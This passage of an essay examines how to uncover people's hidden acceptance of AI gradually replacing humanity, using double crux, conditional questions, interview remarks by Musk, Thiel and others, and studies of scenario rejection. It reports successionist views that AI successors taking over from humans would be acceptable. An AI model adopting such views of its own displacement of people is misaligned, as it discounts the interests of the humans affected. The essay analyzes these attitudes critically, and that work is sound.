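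The facilitator's questions, like conditional questions, require someone to suppose something. But the person responds by changing their position or refusing to, rather than by rating how bad something would be.

### A worked conversation about slowing AI

Fiona wants governments to slow AI development, and Gabe doesn't. They are arguing about the same future, in which AIs gradually take over the economy, people have fewer and fewer children, and within two centuries the last humans die of old age while the AIs carry on. Fiona thinks there is a 30% chance of this, and Gabe thinks 3%. They spend an hour arguing about the probability.

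A facilitator then asks each of them to suppose that the other is right. Fiona says she would no longer want to slow AI down if the chance were only 3%, because doing so would delay medicines. Gabe says he still wouldn't want to slow it down if the chance were 30%.

Gabe could have several reasons for this. He may think slowing AI in one country would achieve nothing because others would carry on. So the facilitator asks him to suppose that every country would slow down together, and that this would remove the danger completely and do no more harm than Fiona thinks. Gabe still says no. The facilitator then asks a conditional question: "Suppose it has happened. The last humans have died of old age and the AIs are carrying on. How bad is that?" Fiona rates it at 100. Gabe says it would be a bit sad, but that the AIs would be our children in a way, and rates it at 5.

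One more question confirms that this is the reason: "Suppose the chance is still 30%. If you agreed with Fiona about how bad this outcome would be, would you want to slow AI down?" Gabe says that of course he would.

The formula for expected badness explains their answers. Suppose that, like Ana and Ben, they favor slowing AI only when the expected badness is above 10.

| What they suppose | Fiona | Gabe |
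|---|---|---|
| Their own probability and rating | 30% × 100 = 30, slow down | 3% × 5 = 0.15, don't |
| The other's probability | 3% × 100 = 3, don't | 30% × 5 = 1.5, don't |
| The other's rating | 30% × 5 = 1.5, don't | 3% × 100 = 3, don't |
| The other's probability and rating | 3% × 5 = 0.15, don't | 30% × 100 = 30, slow down |

Fiona has two cruxes, since changing her mind about either the probability or the rating would change her position. Gabe would have to change his mind about both. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* calls Gabe's case a conjunctive crux, and gives the example of someone who would quit their job to start a business only if the new work were more fulfilling and their family wouldn't suffer financially.

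Testing one claim at a time can miss hidden successionism. If the facilitator had done that, Gabe would have truthfully said that neither the probability nor the badness of extinction would change his mind. The facilitator instead learned how bad Gabe thinks extinction would be by holding the probability at 30% and changing the badness rating. How bad extinction would be is a double crux as long as both participants suppose that the chance is 30%.

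Gabe may not have been hiding anything. He really does think the chance is 3%, and at 3% he would oppose slowing AI even if he shared Fiona's values, so he may never have needed to think about values. But "you're exaggerating the risk" was not what Pablo, in an Effective Altruism Forum entry on cruxes, calls a true rejection, because Gabe would still have disagreed with Fiona if she had fully answered that objection.

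The facilitator should also try a higher probability than Fiona's. Someone who rated the outcome's badness at 20 would still oppose slowing AI at a probability of 30% (an expected badness of 6) but would favor it at 60% (an expected badness of 12). Strong enough evidence about the probability would therefore change that person's position, though it would never change Gabe's or Ben's.

### When the crux is a value

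Some of CFAR's advice doesn't fit a disagreement like this one. CFAR recommends talking about what people could observe in the world rather than what is good or bad, and says both people need to be confident that objective truth exists. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's workshop handbook, reasons that two moral and intelligent people who disagree must have different underlying beliefs, because otherwise they would already agree. But Fiona and Gabe could picture the same future in every detail and still rate it at 100 and 5, and they couldn't determine by observation which rating is right.

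Fiona and Gabe have still succeeded by Sabien's standard, which is that both people accept the same if-then statements. They agree that, if there is a 30% chance of AIs outliving us, governments should slow AI down if that would be a terrible loss, but not if it would only be a bit sad. Their confused disagreement about a number has become a clear one about what humanity is worth.

This is useful to Fiona, who can stop sending Gabe new forecasts. It may also help them cooperate. Gabe's rating of 5 was for a peaceful extinction. He might rate a massacre at 95, and then he and Fiona could support the same measures to prevent one. Listeners also learn that they would need to decide what they think of a world without humans before taking Gabe's side, which wasn't obvious while he was only talking about probabilities.

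People who have tried the method disagree about whether such an ending counts as success. In the comments on *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, one person argued that it does, because both sides stop wasting time on arguments that won't change anyone's mind. Another thought the abortion debate would be "miles better" if each side traced its view back to a moral theory. A third had twice used double crux on a practical question and ended up discussing how to add together different people's welfare. Both participants were utilitarians each time, but they still couldn't get the method to work.

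A value crux can also be too close to the original question to help. In one of Tyre's sessions, two people disagreed about whether advertising does more harm than good, and found that their crux was how bad the bad parts of advertising were. One of them later complained in the comments on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* that this seemed to just restate the disagreement. Fiona and Gabe, who had been arguing about the probability by mistake, did better because they separated it from the rating.

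### Arguing about values

Some people think a conversation can continue after it reaches a disagreement about values. In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, Scott Alexander concludes that differences in values are a matter of degree. He rejects a view he attributes to others, that two people who both want to help poor countries can investigate together whether foreign aid works, but nothing can be done if one of them thinks a country should only look after its own citizens. According to a later reply, *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, Alexander argues that people are less principled and more persuadable than they sound. For example, those who say a country is responsible only for its own citizens will often support disaster relief abroad.

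If so, at a probability of 30%, Gabe would favor slowing AI once his rating passed 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33, so Fiona doesn't need to persuade him that losing humanity would be the worst thing imaginable. She could ask whether he would mind if nobody ever again spoke his language or sang to a baby. If he would, his rating of 5 seems too low, and he might raise it.

But he could also remove the inconsistency by deciding that his fondness for human babies is a bias. Shiller, who compares attachment to our species with racial favoritism, would presumably encourage him to. Showing that someone's values are inconsistent gives them a reason to change something, but not necessarily the thing you had in mind. *Beware frictions from altruistic value differences* seems right that vigorous debate about values is healthy but the differences are likely to persist.

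Some apparent value judgments may also turn out to be forecasts. Matthew Barnett, who wrote *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, says in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he is "pretty happy" to grant unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who didn't share his exact values. He considers it largely arbitrary to privilege human values over AI values.

Greenblatt replied that Barnett's essay missed the key considerations even for a utilitarian who cares about the very long term, an argument that doesn't appeal to any special loyalty to humans. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggested that the biggest disagreement was possibly about where moral value will come from. The commenter expected nearly all of it to come from people deliberately trying to create it, and hardly any as a by-product of economic activity. Evidence could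 in principle bear on this forecast.

So Fiona and Gabe should repeat the procedure on his rating. If it jumps when he supposes that the AIs have no inner life, he is like Carla, and they can discuss whether AIs will be conscious. If it stays at 5 whatever he supposes about the AIs, they have probably reached a real difference in values.

### What the method demands

Double crux requires a lot of trust and is probably hardest to use with people whose successionist values are hidden. Tyre says that people speaking in public resist admitting that one claim is a crux for another, because a casual observer might think they were endorsing it. Gabe had to say that he wouldn't much mind the end of humanity. In front of an audience, someone with his values might prefer to say only "3%".

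Speaking privately doesn't solve the problem if the two people distrust each other. CFAR warns that a polite suggestion to discuss the reasons behind your beliefs "sounds like a trap" to someone who sees you as an enemy. One commenter on *Musings on Double Crux* could think of only two people they trusted enough for this kind of conversation, and already talked that way with both of them without using the method.

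Double crux also takes a long time. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for a real disagreement, and spends most of that time dealing with people's defensiveness and translating between their ways of thinking, rather than finding cruxes. *Keep your beliefs cruxy and your frames explicit* says that some disagreements take hours to resolve and others take years. A pollster couldn't do this with 2,000 people, but a researcher could do it with a few dozen, such as AI researchers whose survey answers suggest they might welcome displacement.

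Even a patient and trusting participant may not know what would change their mind. To answer "Would you change your mind if the chance were 30%?", they have to predict their own reaction, and Sabien acknowledges that people sometimes settle a supposed crux and find that their opinion hasn't changed. Gabe could have sincerely told the facilitator that he would support slowing AI at 30%, then thought of a new objection once he saw the evidence. Other people won't accept the supposition at all.

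In *Contra double crux* (2017), Gregory Lewis makes a more basic criticism. He thinks double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ, because most opinions on such subjects rest on many considerations, none of them decisive. This could easily be true of AI policy. In April 2024, for instance, Barnett listed several unusual views that together make him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. Changing his mind about any one of them might make little difference to his position.

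The method's teachers have partial answers for people whose views rest on many considerations. If someone has eight considerations and any five would be enough, CFAR suggests that they just say so and carry on. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* recommends more caution with long lists, since most people can't keep ten considerations in mind at once, and suggests looking for an assumption that several of them share. For someone with many separate objections to slowing AI, that assumption could be that nothing very bad would happen if AI displaced humans, or something quite different, such as a general distrust of governments.

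Lewis also points out that, logically, nobody should be more confident of a belief than of its crux:

confidence in the belief ≤ confidence in the crux

This gives a questioner a clue that doesn't depend on hypotheticals. Suppose Hugo is 95% sure that governments shouldn't slow AI, and says this is because the risk of extinction is small. If he is only 70% sure that the risk is small, that belief can't be a crux for him, or he would be at most 70% sure about the policy. Something else must explain his confidence, perhaps successionism, a belief that slowing AI would never work, or carelessness with percentages. The questioner would still have to ask which.

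Displacement is also very different from the disagreements that suit double crux best. Dan, a CFAR staff member, gave examples of double crux's core uses, such as two members of an online forum deciding whether to revive the forum or build a new one. Those two want roughly the same thing. *Musings on Double Crux* reports that when people met to practice on bigger subjects, they sometimes found that they had very different moral intuitions and couldn't make progress in a reasonable time.

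### How well it works

There is very little measured evidence that double crux works. Sabien writes in the handbook chapter that it "has yet to receive formal study". CFAR's staff collected some figures at workshops, where pairs of participants picked a disagreement and practiced for about 20 minutes. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux, and on average they rated the value of their conversation 7.8 out of 10.

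Participants who found a double crux gave an average rating of 8.1, compared with 7.6 for those who didn't. The gap was twice as large between people who easily found an interesting disagreement (8.1) and people who struggled to (7.1), so having something good to disagree about seems to have mattered more than finding the crux. The participants had chosen to attend the workshop, and CFAR didn't compare their conversations with ordinary ones.

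Lewis suspects that the benefits come from habits the method requires, such as curiosity and a willingness to be wrong, and that searching for a double crux adds nothing. CFAR once tested something close to this at a workshop. Half the participants learned double crux while Sabien talked to the other half about how to disagree honestly and productively. Sabien reported that the double crux group did noticeably better afterwards. But the other group wasn't told to turn their disagreements into specific predictions, and that alone might explain the difference.

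Nobody seems to have tested whether a conversation like Fiona and Gabe's reliably uncovers unstated values. A researcher could test this by privately asking participants to rate a peaceful extinction, then having facilitators who hadn't seen the ratings lead the paired conversations. If the facilitators couldn't identify participants like Gabe after four hours, the survey would be the better tool because it is shorter and cheaper.

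## How people avoid answering the conditional question

When the facilitator told Gabe to suppose that the last humans had died and asked how bad that was, he gave a number. Real people often reply with a forecast, a definition or a question of their own. Some of them may be hiding their values, but others have good reasons not to answer, so a questioner who assumes that everyone who avoids the question is hiding something will misjudge a lot of people.

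The best-documented examples come from interviews, social media and overheard conversations. In several, nobody had asked a proper conditional question, so the speakers weren't dodging one. But their remarks still show what people say instead of judging whether the outcome would be bad, and what a questioner could ask next.

### "That will not happen"

The simplest way to avoid judging a bad outcome is to say it's unlikely. In July 2025 Elon Musk said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk would still want to be there to see it if it turned out badly.

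The first remark is a forecast, and not a very clear one, because it depends on what Musk counts as good for humanity. In the second, he says only that he would want to watch, though it sounds like a reply to "suppose it goes wrong". A volcanologist might love to see an eruption and still badly want to prevent it.

People who answer the conditional question with a forecast may think the forecast is the useful part. When a nervous passenger asks how bad a plane crash would be, a kind seatmate says the plane won't crash. Journalists ask technology executives for predictions all the time, so an executive may not notice being asked for a judgment instead.

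The questioner can concede the forecast: "Let's say you're right, and the chance is one in a million. If it happened anyway, how bad would it be?" The respondent then no longer needs to defend a probability. Until someone asks this, we can infer almost nothing about a respondent's values from "that will not happen," because both Ana and a successionist who expected little from AI would say it.

### "We cannot stop it"

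The employee of a large AI company whom Teslo met in San Francisco told her that humanity's permanent disempowerment, under an AI he hoped would be benevolent, was "not my preferred outcome". But he could see no other option once we achieve superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". He added that disempowerment was still much better than what he feared most, "which is that we might all die".

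He revealed more about his values than most people do. He ranked permanent disempowerment below some future he didn't describe and well above everyone dying, so he doesn't sound like a successionist. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. If he rates everyone's death as 100 on a scale of badness, he could rate disempowerment at 5 or at 50, and only someone near the higher figure would give up much to prevent it. Teslo thought he sounded resigned but was also struck by how casually he said it, which suggests that he minded, though not very much.

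A person may avoid the conditional question by saying that nobody can stop superintelligence. That is a forecast with a probability close to 1, and it leaves open whether the outcome would be bad. They may sincerely believe this, and there is little point in agonizing over something you can't change, but most people think their own death is bad even though it is inevitable.

Teslo could have found out how much he minds by asking, "Suppose every country could agree to stop, and the agreement would hold. Would you want that, and how many years of medical progress would you give up for it?" The number of years would show roughly how much worse he considers disempowerment than the future he prefers.

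It matters that the question covers every country. When the biographer Walter Isaacson asked about AI's threat to human survival, in an interview released on 20 October 2026, Musk said the threat was real but that no individual could halt the global race. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he saw a choice between watching from outside and taking part, which might let him steer the technology. All of this could be true even if governments could stop the race together, and it doesn't show whether Musk would want them to.

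Other remarks about inevitability are ambiguous in similar ways. *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* (Novak, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk told The Economist's editor that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years, and that she pressed him several times on what that meant. He also advised people to "enjoy the ride". The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) called this attitude "philosophical acceptance", but a person can try to enjoy an outcome he would never have chosen.

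The word "must" can also express either a forecast or a value judgment. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) describes technology executives who believe that superintelligent machines will inevitably arrive and that *Homo sapiens* "must step out of the way" when they do. This could mean that humans will have no choice, or that it would be wrong for them to refuse. Only the second is a value judgment, so it is worth asking anyone who says "must" whether it would be wrong to refuse if we could.

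### "They will be our descendants"

Some people deny that AIs would be replacing us, because they count AI successors as family or as human. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1987 that machines would mature into something "transcending everything we know", and that we could take pride in them "when they refer to themselves as our descendants". Most parents expect and want their children to outlive them, so if AIs are our children, it would not be a disaster for them to outlive us.

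Moravec may have meant the word "descendants" seriously. As Wright describes Moravec's vision, human minds would move out of their failing bodies and into computer code. If that worked, some of the machines would be people who had once had bodies, and it would be fair to call them "descendants". The word is less obviously fair for an AI that a company trained from scratch.

People also define "human" differently. An interviewer from Tablet magazine asked Musk whether someone whose entire DNA had been rewritten would still be human. He said yes, provided the person was just like anyone else in everyday interactions and behavioral tests, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a translation published in December under the same main title as the October one. He added that a metal detector or an MRI scan would quickly expose an android, so he apparently would not count even a very convincing robot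 as human.

The questioner should replace the disputed word with a description of who exists: "Nobody alive has a human body, and none of the machines was ever a person. How bad is that?" A second question can change one fact, so that every machine was once a person with a body. Someone who rates the badness of the first future at 80 and the second at 10 wants particular people to continue, while someone who rates both at 10 seems content with successors of any kind.

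This evasion is informative even before the follow-up, because a person who takes pride in machine descendants presumably wants something to carry on after us. But the evasion doesn't show what they think should happen to humans who don't want to become machines.

### "Fine, if something better replaces us"

Teslo has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took our place. This mostly answers the conditional question, but we can't tell which replacements they would accept until they explain what they mean by "better".

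One person might mean anything more intelligent than us, including an AI with no inner life. Another might mean beings wiser, kinder and happier than the best humans who ever lived, and think no AI company will ever build them. The second person could vote for every restriction on AI that the first votes against.

Adding a condition can also be a sensible response when the question doesn't describe the successors, so it's a bit unfair to criticize respondents for doing so.

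A good way to find the lowest standard the person would accept is to follow up with, "Suppose the successors are conscious and exactly as happy and kind as we are. Humans could have carried on, but they didn't. Is that acceptable?" If the answer is no, the questioner can improve the successors step by step until it becomes yes. If it never does, the person was politely saying no when they set a condition.

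### "Bad for whom?"

Someone who hears that human extinction would be bad may ask whose interests count. In the Tablet interview, Musk gave his side of a well-known argument about this with Google co-founder Larry Page. According to Huxiu, Musk told Page at a birthday party in Napa Valley that the future had to contain humans, not only machine consciousness. Page called him a "speciesist" for favoring humans, and Musk asked which team Page was on.

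Musk says he started OpenAI because Page controlled most of the world's best AI researchers and computing power and didn't seem to care whether humanity survived. This is Musk's account of a private argument with someone who became a business rival, so it isn't strong evidence of what Page thinks.

Even if Page said exactly that, he might not have wanted humans to die out. Animal rights philosophers used "speciesist" to mean someone who gives the members of one species more weight merely because of their species. A person can reject that and still think the deaths of eight billion people would be a horror, because those people can think and suffer. But someone who calls another person a speciesist considers a preference for humans unjustified, and so would probably need some other reason to object to a peaceful replacement.

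Asking "bad for whom?" can also be a reasonable request for clarity. Extinction could be very bad for humans and, in some people's opinion, good overall. Musk's reply didn't separate these two judgments, because it demanded loyalty by asking Page to pick a team. It would have been better to ask both "How bad would it be for the humans?" and "How bad would it be, all things considered?" A successionist might answer 90 and 0. Someone who answers 90 and 90 only wanted to know what the question meant.

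### Thiel's long hesitation

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, is probably the best-known person who didn't answer at once. In 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him about technology and stagnation. According to Complex, Thiel called AI better than the alternative, "nothing at all". Douthat then brought up enthusiasts who hope AI will give rise to a "successor species" or let people merge with machines.

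Douthat said to Thiel, "You would prefer the human race to endure." Thiel paused. Douthat told Thiel he was hesitating and then, before Thiel had answered, said, "This is a long hesitation." Douthat then asked, "Should the human race survive?", and Thiel said, "Yes."

Thiel may have paused because he wouldn't mind if humanity died out, but even someone who would mind a great deal would have found Douthat's first question hard to answer in one word. Douthat had just mentioned two very different futures, and people who merge with machines might or might not belong to "the human race". "Endure" could also suggest staying as we are, which Thiel may not have wanted to endorse, since he had been complaining that society would be almost completely stagnant without AI.

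The two questions also differed. Douthat first asked what Thiel would prefer and then what should happen, and people can answer those differently. The second question also no longer mentioned the successor species or the merger. Thiel's "Yes" therefore rules out very little. Someone who wants nothing to change could say it sincerely, and so could someone who wants everyone to upload their minds to computers, if uploaded people count as the human race.

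Douthat could have made his question clearer by splitting it in two. He could have asked Thiel to suppose that everyone alive had freely merged with machines, and to say whether anything important had been lost. Then he could have asked the same about a world where AIs that had never been human had replaced us. Thiel might have hesitated over both questions, but listeners would have known which outcome he was hesitating to judge.

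Changing the subject is harder to interpret than pausing, because the interviewee may think they are answering the question. The interviewer can say, "I'd like to come back to that, but first, would it be bad?" It helps to ask this without commenting on the delay, since pointing it out gives the interviewee a new reason to hurry.

### Musk's bootloader post

Musk once clearly stated both his forecast and his valuation. In a tweet quoted on Quotewise, he hoped that we're "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said that this was unfortunately "increasingly probable". Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, the essay by Ginevra Davis that Teslo quotes, dates the tweet to 3 August 2014.

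On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and several reactions to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it terrifying and wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought Musk had finally revealed his endgame. Dean Ball of OpenAI said Musk had claimed that we were building a successor species.

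Others were more cautious. Teslo wrote that Musk "seems to now have made peace with this possibility". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that Musk had recast his old warning but remained concerned about AI safety.

Musk's bootloader post was a reply to a supporter, not an answer to a question about human extinction. Pearl (2026), in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that Musk had just adopted President Trump's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence" or "SI", and promised to rename one of his companies to match. The supporter, presumably thinking of the old tweet, pointed out that Musk was already calling it SI in 2014. Musk may have been reworking an old line rather than announcing a change in his values.

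Still, the post no longer had the "hope" or the "unfortunately", and people understandably noticed. The critics' reading is plausible, but a milder one is possible. Musk may have meant that if humans do turn out to be a bootloader, spreading intelligence to the stars is the best result a bootloader could have. Someone could say that and still much prefer that humans not be a bootloader, just as all three people in the earlier table of ratings approved of AI successors if humans were doomed anyway.

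The bootloader metaphor also leaves out what happens to humans. Arena Magazine notes that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader after using it. So the obvious follow-up was "In the success you describe, what has happened to the humans?"

The Tablet interviewer came close to asking this in the conversation released on 1 December. The interviewer asked whether it is a tragedy or a law of nature if humans really are a bootloader. This is a poor choice to offer because something can be both, and because it lets a respondent discuss whether the outcome is inevitable instead of whether it is bad. Musk began by forecasting that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. But according to Huxiu, he then said he didn't think humans should bow out because of it.

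This is the closest thing to a clarification, and it counts against the reading that he is ready to replace us. His reasons are less reassuring. He said that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans are adaptable and resilient, at least on Earth, and so should remain as its last line of safety. That is an argument for keeping a backup, and it would no longer apply if the machines turned out to be perfectly reliable. Someone should ask him whether he would still want humans around in that case. He might well, since in the same interview he recalled insisting on it to Page.

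Musk's favorite future is that of Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent AIs look after humans and help them flourish. Humans survive in that future but could well be disempowered, and asking Musk only whether humans should survive would miss that.

### When the question is a trap

People who decline to answer sometimes have a legitimate complaint about the question. People probably want a quick yes to Douthat's first wording more than a thoughtful reply. A respondent who says "yes" reveals little, one who says "no" will quickly become notorious, and one who says "it depends" has to explain what it depends on before the interviewer interrupts.

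The fear of being quoted is well founded too. A host of the podcast Straight White American Jesus said that Thiel's interview "was clipped endlessly". People can share a clip of a pause without the sentences that came before it. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* found the whole conversation deeply disturbing, but said that Thiel had said nothing "overtly monstrous".

People who would welcome a world without humans have even more reason to keep quiet. According to Huxiu, Musk told Tablet's interviewer that anyone who thinks the Earth would be better off with nobody on it should start with themselves. Few people would volunteer an opinion that attracts this reply. So a successionist and a person with a complicated but harmless view could both call the question a trap, with some justification.

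Other respondents can't make sense of what they have to suppose. If asked to imagine humanity peacefully handing the world to AI, Torres might reply that a peaceful handover is impossible. Torres argues that supporters of such futures haven't thought deeply about how the transition would happen when almost nobody wants it. A person who thinks that only living bodies can have feelings may find "conscious software" as puzzling as a square circle. The questioner should ask which supposition causes the problem, then offer the closest version the person can imagine. Otherwise, people may rate a different scenario without saying so, as experiments on rejected stipulations show.

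Privacy deals with the fear of being quoted. Survey researchers sometimes use a method called randomized response, in which each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads must say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Suppose that the question is "Would you accept AI replacing humanity?" and that 54% say yes:

share who would really accept it = (54% − 50%) ÷ 50% = 8%

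Nobody can hold a "yes" against the person who gave it, because it may only mean that the coin landed heads. The method works for a few thousand AI researchers if they trust the coin and follow the rules, but it can't reveal what a particular person, such as Peter Thiel, thinks.

### How much an evasion reveals

However sinister an evasion sounds, it is evidence of successionist values only if successionists use it more often than other people do. The reply percentages in the table below are invented, because nobody has measured how often either group gives these replies. The share of interviewees who are successionists, one in ten, is also invented.

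| Reply | Successionists who reply this way | Others who reply this way | Chance that someone who replies this way is a successionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That will not happen" | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| "We cannot stop it" | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| A long pause | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| "You're a speciesist" | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| "They will be our descendants" | 30% | 4% | 45% |

For the pause, the calculation is:

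(10% × 60%) ÷ (10% × 60% + 90% × 20%) = 25%

On these numbers, successionists are three times as likely as others to pause, yet three quarters of the people who pause are not successionists, because others far outnumber them. The replies in the last two rows reveal more because they contain a value judgment about who deserves our loyalty or who counts as our heir. The replies in the first two rows are forecasts, which people with any values can make. The table omits replies that add a condition because a person who would accept extinction if something better followed has already made a value judgment, though an incomplete one.

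A follow-up question can make a failure to answer much more informative by removing most of the innocent reasons for it. Suppose the people who paused are asked again in private, with a clear description of the future and as much time as they like. If half of the successionists among them still won't answer, but only 5% of the others, then a person who refuses again has a 77% chance of being a successionist.

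## Evidence that people change the scenario they are given

A respondent who changes a conditional question before giving a rating is harder to notice than one who refuses to answer. On reading that happy, conscious AIs have peacefully replaced humanity, a respondent might decide that the AIs are only pretending to be happy, and rate a future full of unfeeling machines. This is scenario rejection, which means answering a hypothetical while disbelieving or altering its premises. Unlike Dev, who had to guess whether the AIs were conscious because nobody told him, this respondent ignored what the questioner said.

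The evidence comes from hypotheticals about incest, virtual lives and medical tests. None of the researchers asked about AI displacing humans, so their percentages may not apply to that question, but their methods for detecting when people reject a scenario should still work.

### Julie and Mark

In a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made famous, a brother and sister named Julie and Mark have sex once while on vacation. They use two kinds of birth control, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In 2000 Haidt and his colleagues reported interviews with 31 students about such stories. Whenever a student said the siblings had done wrong, the interviewer replied that nobody had come to any harm. Only 20% of students said at first that the siblings' behavior was OK, and 32% said so by the end. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly keeping a moral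 judgment without reasons to support it.

The conclusion depends on whether the students accepted that the sex was harmless. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) checked this by asking 24 other students to read the story and rate how believable they found four parts of it, from 0 to 100.

| What the students had to believe | Average believability |
|---|---|
| The siblings will keep it secret | 83 |
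| They will never do it again | 37 |
| It won't damage their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or people close to them | 20 |

Every student rated at least one of the four at 40 or lower.

Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 more students in a similar way to test whether Haidt's interviewer had talked students out of such doubts. Of these, 21 disapproved of the siblings. The interviewer told 19 of the 21 that it was "a given" that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but 17 withdrew at least one of their reasons. In all, 15 students seemed dumbfounded, saying at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said no when the researchers asked whether they could believe there would be no bad consequences.

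The interviewer then pointed out the contradiction to 17 students, who all admitted that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or thought they had to answer as if no harm could occur. Insisting on the stipulation had hardly changed their beliefs, though it had changed what they were willing to say.

An interviewer who asked about a peaceful end to humanity could easily make the same mistake. The respondent might object that the last humans would be miserable, and the interviewer would reply that they are content. After a few rounds, the respondent might stop arguing and say that the ending just seems wrong. The interviewer would then conclude that this person values humanity for its own sake, when the respondent may still be imagining that the last humans are miserable.

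In their last study, Royzman and colleagues asked 53 students whether the siblings' behavior was OK, and 68% said no. Four weeks later they asked the same students whether they could believe that the behavior had done no harm, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody. Only 14 students believed the behavior was harmless and thought that breaking a norm harmlessly was acceptable. Ten of those 14 had approved of the siblings' behavior. The researchers interviewed the other four, and only one kept disapproving and could not or would not resolve the contradiction. They therefore estimated the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, compared with the 68% that Haidt's interviews suggested.

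One in 53 slightly understates how common dumbfounding is, because 39 of those students could never have counted as dumbfounded. One in 14, or 7%, is a fairer figure, though 14 people are too few to establish a rate. Students may also have expected harm because they already disapproved of incest. Royzman and colleagues accept that possibility, but argue that someone who sincerely expects harm has a reason to object, wherever the expectation came from. That is a good defense of the students' rationality, but a researcher who wants to know whether people object to incest itself, or to losing humanity itself, still needs to know whether the disapproval came before the expectation of harm.

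### Nozick's experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experiences they wanted. Once inside, they would think it was real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers have treated this as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Nozick included plenty of happiness in the scenario to see whether people cared about anything else, as someone does when asking about happy AI successors.

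The philosopher Dan Weijers asked 79 students whether they would prefer reality or Nozick's experience machine, and why (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). Of these, 66 (84%) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine rejected a stipulation of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had said that everyone else could plug in too.

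Expertise doesn't seem to do much to stop people from changing a scenario. The same encyclopedia article describes a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, which found that among people who preferred reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople had rejected a stipulation or added details of their own. The philosopher Ben Bramble argued that the machine couldn't provide the pleasures of love and friendship because AI was too primitive, although Nozick had stipulated that it could. AI researchers who know the limits of today's systems might find it just as hard to suppose that an AI is conscious.

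People can also accept every stipulation and still answer for a reason the questioner didn't have in mind. Felipe De Brigard suspected people refuse to enter the experience machine because they don't want to leave the life they know. He told students they had been living in one all along and asked whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports what they chose.

| What students heard about their real life | Would return to reality |
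|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people mainly wanted to live in reality, more of De Brigard's students should have chosen to leave, especially for Monaco. But each group had only 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one person. De Brigard also didn't ask his students Nozick's original question, and they might have answered it differently from Weijers's students. The encyclopedia article gives only the 13% figure, which exaggerates the effect of reversing the question because the students in that group would have been returning to prison. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still thinks attachment to the status quo may influence the choice, along with dislike of risk.

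Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tried to remove both problems. He removed irrelevant factors from the scenario, such as details that might distract people, and asked participants to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. In this version 55% chose the machine, around 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's original. Weijers attributes 16 points of the increase to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to the stranger having already spent half his life in the machine.

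Some of what looks like attachment to the status quo may be attachment to particular people. Basil Smith, another philosopher, pointed out that De Brigard's students would have had to leave everyone they knew. In a later test by Weijers, 42% of 140 Americans said accepting a permanent place in a machine would be the best thing for themselves. Another 101 Americans read that all their family and friends had already accepted places in separate machines, and 68% of them said the same.

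A question about displacement also asks people to give up the world they know. A questioner could test how much that matters by reversing the scenario: "The last humans died peacefully a thousand years ago, and conscious AIs have lived good lives ever since. They could bring humans back and put them in charge, and everyone would be just as happy. Should they?" Someone who rates replacement at 80 but wouldn't bring humans back may care more about the people and customs we have now than about humans running the world. That isn't obviously a bias, since most people would also rather keep their own children than swap them for slightly happier ones.

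### Scenario adjustment and protest answers

Scenario rejection occurs in stated-preference surveys, in which economists ask how much people would pay for things they can't buy in a shop, such as cleaner air or a new way to prevent disease. Economists distinguish two ways respondents depart from the scenario.

A protest answer is a refusal for reasons unrelated to what the person wants. Someone who wants to avoid cancer may turn down a prevention program because they don't believe it would work. In scenario adjustment, people replace a detail they find implausible with one they believe, then answer the question. *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research* (Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson, 2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) gives the example of a man whose family has a history of heart disease at 50. He reads that he would get it at 70, but decides how much to pay as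 if it would start at 50.

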